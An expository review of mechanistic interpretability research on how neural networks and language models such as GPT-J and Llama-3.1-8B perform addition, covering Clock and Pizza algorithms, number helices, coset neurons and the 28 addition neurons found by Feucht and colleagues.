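Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, had already seen the doubled phase in networks with constant attention. They used it to explain how ReLU neurons, which don't square anything, reach nearly the same result. With very many neurons, the sum over phases becomes an integral:

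$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \frac23\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the rectangles' total area differed from the true integral by 3 to 5%. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, excluding neurons whose input was mainly constant.

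This description is much shorter than a list of 512 rules, since a frequency, a phase and a strength for each neuron determine nearly everything it does. To test how useful the description is, Yip and colleagues used it to put an upper bound on the MLP's error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of inputs. The bounds were 48 to 70% of the integral's typical size, which is tight enough to constrain the network but much looser than the actual error.

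Most of the neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which raises the logit of the right answer for the opposite pairs that the main wave handles badly. With this correction, the Clock formula explains 98% of the variance in the supposed Pizza network's logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Anyone who had reduced each neuron to its main wave would have dismissed the correction as noise.

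An algorithm can also form gradually, as the heuristic neurons in Pythia did. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well their network would perform during training if it had only the five frequencies it ended up using. The mechanism grew steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose only when the network lost what it had memorised.

### One algorithm or several

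Zhong and colleagues treated the Clock and the Pizza as different algorithms and reported a sharp transition between them as they varied the strength of attention. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied all the neurons of one frequency together as a single unit. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, the inputs to such a group form the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. Hundreds of further training runs gave nearly identical results for the two designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

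Zhong and colleagues compared logits and gradients, which clearly differ between their two example networks, while the other group's disc describes the input to the neurons. Networks can share an intermediate shape and still process it somewhat differently, so whether they run the same algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm has to specify.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a template general enough to cover all the known solutions. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders for suitable smaller moduli. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a set called a coset, and the answer is the only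 number in both cosets.

A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle of one frequency. Each neuron fires on such a set, and the network finds the answer where the sets overlap. They prove that a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. When the researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves, networks with up to four layers stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. For $p = 66$, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

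This account is close to a bag of heuristics. Each neuron follows a fuzzy rule about where the answer lies, and many rules together single it out, as in Llama. In the small networks, however, one formula generates all the rules. A neuron's frequency and phase fix both the inputs it responds to and the answers it promotes, a link that a list of unrelated rules would lack. But a template that fits every network made of waves explains little about how a particular network carries it out.

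### Cosets or representations

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. Permutations form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and so do the numbers under modular addition. Mathematicians often represent a group by giving each operation a matrix, so that combining two operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The Clock is a special case in which the matrix for the number $a$ is a rotation by the angle $\omega a$. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks trained on other groups also multiply such matrices.

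In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for permutations of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that track membership in cosets, such as the set of all permutations that put item 5 in position 1. One of these neurons adds a value for the first permutation to a value for the second, and the two cancel when the combined permutation belongs to the coset. For five items, 25 facts of the form "item $i$ is in position $j$" are enough to identify any permutation.

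In 228 trained networks, the inputs to over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. When Stander and colleagues reversed the sign of the values for only one of the two permutations, the cancellation failed and accuracy fell to 0%, but it stayed at 100% when they reversed both. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the networks even more confident in the right answers, as one would expect if the neurons mainly signal whether their input is zero. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case of single-number matrices. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce the patterns in the logits that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence for matrix multiplication.

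In these networks, the interventions support a description based on coset membership, which the researchers found by looking at single neurons, more than the elegant description based on matrices. A mathematical description can match a network's outputs without describing how it computes them. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear for every group.

### A basis that the analyst has to know

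Sine waves were an obvious thing to look for in modular addition, because its numbers lie on a circle by definition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) examines modular multiplication, where that guess is slightly wrong. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on this task used all frequencies at once, with no simple pattern. Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113 and likewise found that none of its 512 neurons had a single dominant frequency.

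He then sorted the numbers by their exponents as powers of 3. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. In this order, 496 of the same 512 neurons had a single dominant frequency, and the network appeared to run the Clock algorithm on the exponents. The apparent disorder was an artefact of the original input order. Nikankin and colleagues mapped Llama's neurons with the operands in numerical order, which shows range rules well but could hide other patterns.

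*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy by deriving the waves from the training data instead of assuming them. In modular addition, increasing $a$ by one shifts the answers for every $b$ by one place, and sine waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. The same method correctly predicted the structure that a network develops for XOR, a logical operation on binary digits. But the derivation assumes a two-layer network with very small initial weights and complete knowledge of the task's statistics, which nobody has for the text that language models learn from.

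The algorithm is also known for only some of these networks. Zhong and colleagues found circular number representations in only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and in 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others placed numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain their algorithms. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric solution beyond classifiers of this kind, in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

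All these networks learned a single task, so their neurons were used for nothing else. Llama's neurons also process ordinary text. Its sums don't wrap around, so it has to get the size of the answer right as well as the last digit. Circles could supply the digit, but the size requires something more, such as the linear component of the number helix that other researchers have described in GPT-J.

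## The number helix in GPT-J

Researchers described addition in language models in terms of waves before anyone proposed a helix. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, on additions with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen problems correctly. They split each block's effect on the logits of the possible answers into waves. A wave of period 2 raises the logits of all the even answers or all the odd ones, while a wave of period 520 raises those of a broad range of neighbouring answers. When they removed the slow, long-period waves from the MLP blocks, accuracy fell to 36%, and the wrong answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100. When they removed the fast, short-period waves from the attention blocks, accuracy fell to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6. Removing the fast waves from the MLP blocks, or the slow ones from the attention blocks,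 lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The fast waves came from ordinary pre-training on text. The same network trained on addition from random weights had none and reached only 94.4% accuracy. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54% when trained from random weights, but 100% when the researchers gave it number vectors from a pre-trained model.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, published in February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a complete addition mechanism in models without special training. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Pythia did far better than in the experiments of Nikankin and colleagues, which used larger numbers and a barer prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that all three models use a form of the Clock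 algorithm, a procedure for adding angles already known from small networks. Most of their detailed evidence comes from GPT-J, because neurons are easier to study in its plain MLP blocks than in Llama's gated ones.

### Fitting the shape

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on 360 numbers and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. Its Fourier spectrum had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The spectrum is somewhat fragile, since the peak at period 2 disappears if the analysis includes 361 numbers instead of 360. They also found a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost in a straight line. The line breaks off at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. The rest of the work covers only two-digit operands.

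They combined the line and the circles in one formula for the vector $h_a$ of a number $a$:

$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big]$$

$B(a)$ has nine entries, one of which, the sine with period 2, is zero for every whole number. $C$ is a matrix whose nine columns are directions in the residual stream. For the number 37, the formula gives 37 steps along the line, 7/10 of a turn on the circle of period 10, and 37/100 of a turn on the circle of period 100. The researchers call this shape a generalised helix, since it has four circles where an ordinary helix, like a spring, has one.

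To find $C$, they reduced the vectors to their 100 principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then fitted the nine columns by linear regression and converted the result back to the full residual stream. They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the spectrum, and chose the period 100 partly because it was prominent there and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

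### Patching the fitted shape into the model

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, the researchers ran the model on a prompt with a different first number, $a'+b$, and replaced the vector at that number's position with the fitted helix for $a$. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer to $a+b$. For comparison, they patched in the real vector for $a$, its first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, or a nine-term polynomial. The table gives each method's result at its best layer.

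| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

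For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real vector and the principal components have 73%, even though the principal components preserve part of the real activation and the helix uses only values computed from $a$. The directions in which activations vary most across numbers are evidently not quite the ones that matter most for addition.

The scores for the circles alone show that the line contributes little. The circle of period 100 makes only one turn over the numbers from 0 to 99, so it already separates small numbers from large ones. The fitted direction for the sine of period 100 also overlaps with the line.

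Several controls make it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. The helix still beat the principal components on numbers left out of the fit. When the researchers assigned the numbers to the vectors in random order, the fitted helix had no useful effect on the model. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

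The principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, and on division even the polynomial matched the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that GPT-J's number vectors probably have structure beyond the helix that these tasks use.

### From two helices to one

The proposed mechanism has four steps. GPT-J represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own positions. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices to the equals sign. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and the MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

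To study the copying step, the researchers patched attention heads in groups and found that 20 of the 448 heads account for 84% of the effect of all the heads together. They sorted these 20 heads by replacing each head's output with a fitted helix. Eleven heads carry the helices of $a$ and $b$, which other blocks then use. Five heads, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, carry the helix of the sum directly to the logits. Four heads in layers 15 to 18 carry a mixture. With their outputs replaced this way, the heads kept almost 80% of their joint effect.

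The researchers divided the MLP blocks into builders and readers by comparing each block's total effect on the answer with its direct effect, the part that reaches the logits without passing through later blocks. Up to layer 18, most of the effect is indirect, and a helix for $a+b$ fits the blocks' outputs increasingly well. From layer 19, the helix fits less well and more of the effect is direct.

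The most striking evidence for the sum helix comes from an experiment that replaced the whole residual stream vector at the equals sign with a helix for $a+b$ alone. At some layers, this nine-parameter fit restored the answer better than 27 principal components did. The nine parameters are the entries of $B(a+b)$, and the matrix $C$ contains many more fitted numbers. Even so, a vector that depends only on the sum reproduces most of the original vector's effect on the answer, so at those layers GPT-J has combined the two operands and represents the result in much the same form as an ordinary number.

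Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J uses circles for sums that never wrap around because circles protect the answer from noise. To test this, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by adding positions along it. The line fitted closely ($R^2 = 0.997$), but for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A small error is enough to land on a neighbouring number on a line of a hundred numbers, but is less likely to do so on a circle of period 10, where neighbours are a tenth of a turn apart.

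### One neuron, two descriptions

GPT-J has 458,752 neurons, too many to patch one by one, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect from the gradient, which predicts how the output responds to a small change. They kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons, and set the rest to their averages. GPT-J could still complete 80% of the prompts. Nikankin and colleagues had also found that a small share of neurons is enough, and they had gone on to label each one with a rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead described the input to each neuron, before the nonlinearity, with one formula:

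$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t}\Big[c_t\,t+\sum_{T}c_{T,t}\cos\frac{2\pi(t-d_{T,t})}{T}\Big]$$

Here $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, and $T$ for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The formula has 27 adjustable parameters per neuron, and it has to match the neuron's input on 10,000 prompts. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with the predicted ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its accuracy.

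This falls well short of the result of the same test in Nanda and colleagues' small network, which lost no accuracy. The missing quarter in GPT-J could come from waves with other periods, from other structure in the number vectors, or from neurons that do something else.

Such a fit is to be expected if the residual stream contains helices for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, because a neuron's input is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates and would therefore be a mixture of exactly these waves and lines. A neuron would fit the formula equally well whether it belonged to a bag of heuristics or to a Clock. The fit therefore supports the helix as a description of the neurons' inputs, but doesn't show what the neurons compute from them.

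A neuron that takes several waves as input can follow a sharp rule. For example, a neuron could add three waves with periods 10, 5 and 2, each peaking at sums ending in 5, and pass the result through a ReLU with a threshold of 0.5.

| Last digit of $a+b$ | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of period 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
| Wave of period 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
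| Wave of period 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Total input | 3.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −2.12 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Activation | 2.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule "result ends in 5" describes this neuron's activation without exception, while the waves describe its input. Range rules can arise in a similar way. A wave of period 100 with its peak at 65 is high for sums from 50 to 80 and from 150 to 180, and a contribution from the line can suppress the lower range. The remaining activation looks like that of the Llama neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180.

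As in the small networks, the wave description is more economical when many neurons share the same few periods. But a neuron's activation also depends on its threshold, whose effect is easier to see in the rule. The wave description is also less complete for the neurons' outputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the 693 neurons with the largest direct effects and found that each typically promotes and suppresses the possible answers periodically, often with the same period as its input. However, simple trigonometric functions did not fit these outputs well. In the small networks, by contrast, a neuron's input phase also determined which answers it promoted.

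What we can infer from a neuron's rule depends on the neuron's layer. By layer 24 of GPT-J, the sum helix is already present, and a neuron there that fires for sums ending in 5 helps to turn the helix into a word. Any model that works out a sum in an internal code needs neurons to translate it, whatever algorithm produced the sum. Nikankin and colleagues took their heuristic neurons from the upper half of Llama, where their probes could already decode the answer. Some of those neurons may also be translating the answer, in which case their narrow rules would be poor evidence about how Llama adds.

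### The step nobody isolated

The account is weakest at its third step, in which two helices become one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use the same trigonometric identities as the Clock algorithm in small networks, but they could not find this calculation in the model. Feucht and colleagues likewise object that earlier work on number geometry did not show how a model computes with that geometry.

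The gap is serious because this step distinguishes the Clock from its rivals. The Pizza algorithm also starts with circles for $a$ and $b$ and ends with an answer that depends on the angle of the sum. A bag of heuristics could do the same. Many neurons in layers 14 to 18 could each respond to some combinations of $a$ and $b$ and add a small vector to the residual stream, with these vectors adding up to the right point on the helix. The experiments show where the step happens and what its inputs and outputs are, but a table of sums would pass the same tests.

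Either a helix or a bag of heuristics could explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same tendency in GPT-J with a different prompt, where 93% of wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. We would expect this pattern if the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 are precise and the representation of size is vague. But a bag of heuristics would make the same mistakes if its rules for last digits were more reliable than its range rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked whether the model fails to carry, which should make answers that are 10 too low more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference and concluded that the fault lies in reading the sum helix, although a test of this kind could miss a modest effect.

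The evidence is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the main model in the heuristic account. Its vectors for $a$ fit the helix well, but replacing its state at the equals sign with the helix for $a+b$ works considerably worse than in GPT-J or Pythia. The researchers suggest that gated neurons make other methods of addition possible, and note that the heuristic neurons in Llama have activation patterns unlike those in GPT-J. In a blog post about the paper, they say that models probably use several algorithms coupled together. This is more cautious than the paper's conclusion that all three models use the Clock, and it fits the Llama results better.

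Tracking information through the layers doesn't reveal the missing calculation either. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probes could detect the form of the problem, such as whether the larger number comes first, by about layer 14, carries and sums by about layer 19, and the separate digits of the answer in the deepest layers. The correct token first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that the hundreds digit of the answer becomes easier to separate in deeper layers.

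This order resembles the one in GPT-J, where the sum also appears in the middle layers and the answer token later. Yan takes it as a sign of step-by-step computation, but acknowledges that the probes show only correlation. For example, a probe can learn to detect a carry from the operands and the sum together, even if the model adds without carrying, as it would by adding angles on a circle of period 100.

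### Fourier peaks without usable geometry

Waves in a model's number vectors may also come from the training text and have no role in arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model, and older methods that only assign a vector to each word. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The peaks can therefore arise without any mechanism for addition.

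The researchers therefore tested whether a linear classifier could predict a number's remainder from its vector. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and scored the classifiers from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For the last digit, the classifier scored 85 on the transformer's vectors and close to 0 on those of an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM nevertheless had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer.

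A peak and a low score are compatible because they measure different things. The strength of the waves with period $T$ depends on how far apart the average vectors of the $T$ remainder groups lie:

$$\Phi_T = \frac{N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r-\mu\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is how many numbers there are, $\mu_r$ is the average vector for numbers with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The formula does not include the scatter within each group. Fu and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can beat chance without such waves, but that a classifier may still do barely better than chance however strong the waves are.

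One of their constructions places each number $n$ on a line at 5 times its last digit plus $B$ times the number formed by its other digits. If $B = 0.03$, 7, 17 and 27 lie at 35, 35.03 and 35.06, and the numbers form ten clusters, one for each last digit. If $B = 31$, 7 still lies at 35, but 10 lies at 31 and 11 at 36, and numbers with different last digits are mixed together all along the line. The strength at period 10 is the same in both cases.

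Whether training produces the tidy version depends on several conditions:

- **Data.** When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the peaks survived but the classifiers fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29.
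- **Architecture.** Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to a running total as in a transformer, raised its score for the last digit from chance to 39.
- **Optimiser.** The transformer scored 85 with one common training method, Muon, and 72 with another, AdamW. For a different architecture, Mamba-2, AdamW was slightly better.
- **Tokenizer.** Transformers trained only on addition developed near-perfect remainders for 2, 5 and 10 when long numbers took up several tokens. When each number was one token, the scores stayed near chance.

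Large pre-trained models meet these conditions. Eight of them, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, scored at least 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues did not test GPT-J, but their criticism applies less to the helix account than to an account based only on a spectrum, because patching shows that GPT-J responds to the fitted shape.

A spectral peak may reflect only the training text. A successful classifier shows that the information is available, and successful patching shows that the model responds to it. None of these results reveals the operation that produces the answer. To find it, researchers have to examine the weights and neurons that act on the shape.

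Other studies support a causal role for precise waves in some models. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe from sine waves and found that it misread only four number tokens in a small Llama model. When they adjusted these tokens' vectors to fit the general pattern, errors on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found similar wave patterns across model families and in most layers, including in ordinary prose. But Kadlčík and colleagues also found that OLMo 2 32B, an open model, made errors on only 0.05% of additions, although its number vectors hardly resembled waves. Its later layers might still convert them into waves, but accurate addition evidently does not require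 circular number vectors at the input.

Waves that can be read from a model's number vectors also don't always show in its behaviour. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) studied multiplication errors in small models. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one in 93% of cases, compared with about 44% by chance. A separate, reliable signal for parity would explain this. Llama-3.2-3B showed no such tendency, even though Fu and colleagues could read parity from its number vectors perfectly. Llama was right on only 25% of the problems, so its errors may have been too haphazard to show a pattern.

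## Twenty-eight addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

The GPT-J experiments never isolated the step where a model adds two numbers. In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues looked for this step in Llama-3.1-8B, where the evidence for a sum helix had been weakest. They traced much of this step to 28 neurons in one layer and showed which circles those neurons write to. Their study connects neurons and number geometry more directly than earlier work on large models.

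### Addition in questions about the calendar

The researchers gave Llama sums such as "6+8=", with both numbers from 1 to 100, and questions about months, days of the week and hours on a 24-hour clock, such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama got 97% of the sums right. On questions about a time at most one full cycle ahead, it got 82% right for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours.

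A model could answer the question about August by moving six places around a circle of twelve months, using the Clock algorithm with a modulus of 12. It could also turn August into 8, add 6, and turn 14 into February. Llama's mistakes suggest that it uses the second method. Every answer was right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but accuracy fell to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and to 31% for sums from 25 to 36. A model that moved around a circle should not do worse after passing December, because the step from December to January is like any other.

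To find where Llama combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which subspace holds a given piece of information. Take the prompts "six months after October" and "two months after April". If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from the first run into the second should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October. The new vector is

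$$h_{\text{new}} = h + RR^{\top}(h' - h)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream vector in the second run, $h'$ is the one in the first run, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions. The search adjusts these directions until the copying works as often as possible. The researchers allowed up to 16 directions out of 4,096. For each task they trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512 others.

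All four searches identified the MLP block of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Just before this block, the researchers could swap the starting month with 93% success and the offset with 98%. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and they could now swap the answer with 85% success. For plain sums, swapping the answer after the block worked 97% of the time, but before the block, swapping either number worked only 62 to 64% of the time, perhaps because Llama had already partly mixed the two numbers.

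### Moving a sum from one task to another

These success rates are less impressive than they look, because the search optimises the directions for the same effect that the test measures. Transfer between tasks is harder to explain away, because the researchers trained nothing to produce it. They copied the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, using the subspaces they had already found for the two tasks. If Llama handles months as numbers, it should answer "February" whatever the question was. At layer 18, this worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly on its own. It worked at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of calendar question.

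In the other direction, they copied the answer from "six months after August" into a plain sum. In more than 60% of transfers from month questions, Llama gave the expected sum or, strangely, that sum plus 100 (14 or 114 in this example). It never gave a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, yet they produced different numbers after the transfer. So at layer 18 Llama represents the sum and has not yet reduced it to a month.

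The transfer also revealed the correct sum for 63% of the questions that Llama had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. This suggests that Llama often adds correctly but fails to convert the sum into a month, here 30 into June. Feucht and colleagues did not study how it makes this conversion. Llama's accuracy falls as the sums get larger, as we would expect if it had memorised which month goes with each number, most reliably for small numbers. An orderly addition step could therefore feed into a conversion step that is still a bag of heuristics.

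Weekdays fit the pattern less neatly. The transfers worked only when the researchers counted Monday as 5, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. They call this part of their results messy. The two numberings may be equivalent. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 are the same point on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 that Llama mainly uses for weekdays.

### How the researchers chose the neurons

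The researchers next looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to the answer subspace. They scored each neuron by the share of its output vector $v_n$ that lies inside the subspace:

$$\omega_n = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} v_n\rVert}{\lVert v_n\rVert}$$

With 16 directions out of 4,096, a random vector would score about 0.06. For plain sums, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

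They then measured accuracy under three separate interventions: setting these 28 neurons to zero, setting all the other MLP neurons in layer 18 to zero, and reversing the signs of the 28 activations. The calendar questions in the table require looking ahead by at most one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |
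| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |

Removing the 28 neurons does far more damage than removing the thousands of other neurons in the layer. The effect also appears when the questions are reworded, for example as questions about a deadline.

However, these tests left every other layer working, so "only the 28 kept" does not mean that 28 neurons can add on their own. Without them, Llama still gets 24% of sums right, far more than chance. In the related Llama-3-8B, setting 320 neurons to zero had reduced accuracy on addition to 0.3%. The 28 neurons appear to carry out most of one important step, after which other neurons still have to turn the sum into a token.

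Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama also uses shared neurons for arithmetic presented as symbols, word problems and Python code. The calendar results extend this reuse to questions that contain no arithmetic symbols and where most of the answers are not numbers.

### Six groups of neurons and six circles

Feucht and colleagues plotted each neuron's average activation against the sum and saw waves. The neurons fell into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Two neurons had period 2, and six had period 5.

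They also checked where each neuron writes. For every period up to 150, they trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of the sum from the residual stream, which gave one plane for each period. They compared the neurons' output vectors with these planes. Every neuron wrote most strongly to the plane whose period matched that of its activations. The output vectors of different groups were perpendicular, so the groups hardly interfere with one another.

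The researchers selected the neurons only by their output vectors, without looking at when they fire, so the match between when they fire and what they write is not a product of the selection. In the small modular addition networks, a similar link between a neuron's inputs and outputs was the main sign that the neurons' separate rules came from one formula. In GPT-J, however, simple waves described the neurons' outputs poorly.

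Llama's gated neurons are also well suited to combining two numbers, because each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On questions about hours, the gate weights in 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one input and the up weights mainly the other. In neuron 8887, for example, which is in the group with period 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up weights respond when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The neuron therefore responds most strongly to some of the sums that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5. In the other 11 neurons, both sets of weights read both inputs, as they do in all 28 neurons on plain sums.

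Feucht and colleagues suggest that the split helps the model to use multiplication, but they do not derive a formula. An idealised neuron shows why multiplication would help. Suppose its gate supplies $\cos(\omega a+\varphi)$ and its up weights supply $\cos(\omega b+\varphi)$, where $\omega = 2\pi/T$ and $\varphi$ is the neuron's phase. The product is

$$\tfrac12\cos\big(\omega(a+b)+2\varphi\big)+\tfrac12\cos\omega(a-b)$$

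The first term depends on the sum and the second on the difference. The second term is the same for every phase, so it cancels if the group's output vectors point evenly around the circle, leaving a vector at the angle of $a+b$. Llama's real gates let through mainly positive values, which makes the product less exact. When the researchers added up the actual outputs of the six neurons with period 5, the total still pointed roughly to the right place on the circle.

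This is stronger evidence for adding angles than the evidence from GPT-J, because it includes the neurons that do the combining. But nobody has yet replaced these neurons' activations with values from a formula, the strict test that the small networks passed.

The heuristic labels would probably fit many of these neurons too. Neuron 8409, from the group with period 10, fires in the same pattern for 06:00 and 16:00, which looks like a modulo rule about an operand. But describing the neurons by period explains why they form groups, why each group writes to its own plane, and why the same pattern appears for months and hours, which a list of 28 rules would not explain.

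### How the neurons add 18 and 4

For the question "four hours after 18:00", Feucht and colleagues drew each neuron's output as an arrow in the plane of its group. In the planes with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the arrows added up to a vector that pointed towards 22. Each plane gives only the remainder of the sum when divided by its period, so the planes must be combined to identify the sum. The last column of the table shows how many numbers from 0 to 99 remain possible after each row.

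| Period | 18 + 4 on this circle | Angle of the sum | Angle between neighbouring numbers | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0° | 180° | 50 |
| 5 | 3 + 4 = 7, which becomes 2 | 144° | 72° | 10 |
| 10 | 8 + 4 = 12, which becomes 2 | 72° | 36° | 10 |
| 20 | 18 + 4 = 22, which becomes 2 | 36° | 18° | 5 |

The five remaining numbers are 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82. On a 24-hour clock they would stand for 02:00, 22:00, 18:00, 14:00 and 10:00, so the model can't answer until it has chosen between them. A circle of period 50 or 100 would distinguish them, because the five numbers lie at least 72° apart on either one. But the neurons with these periods were almost inactive on this question.

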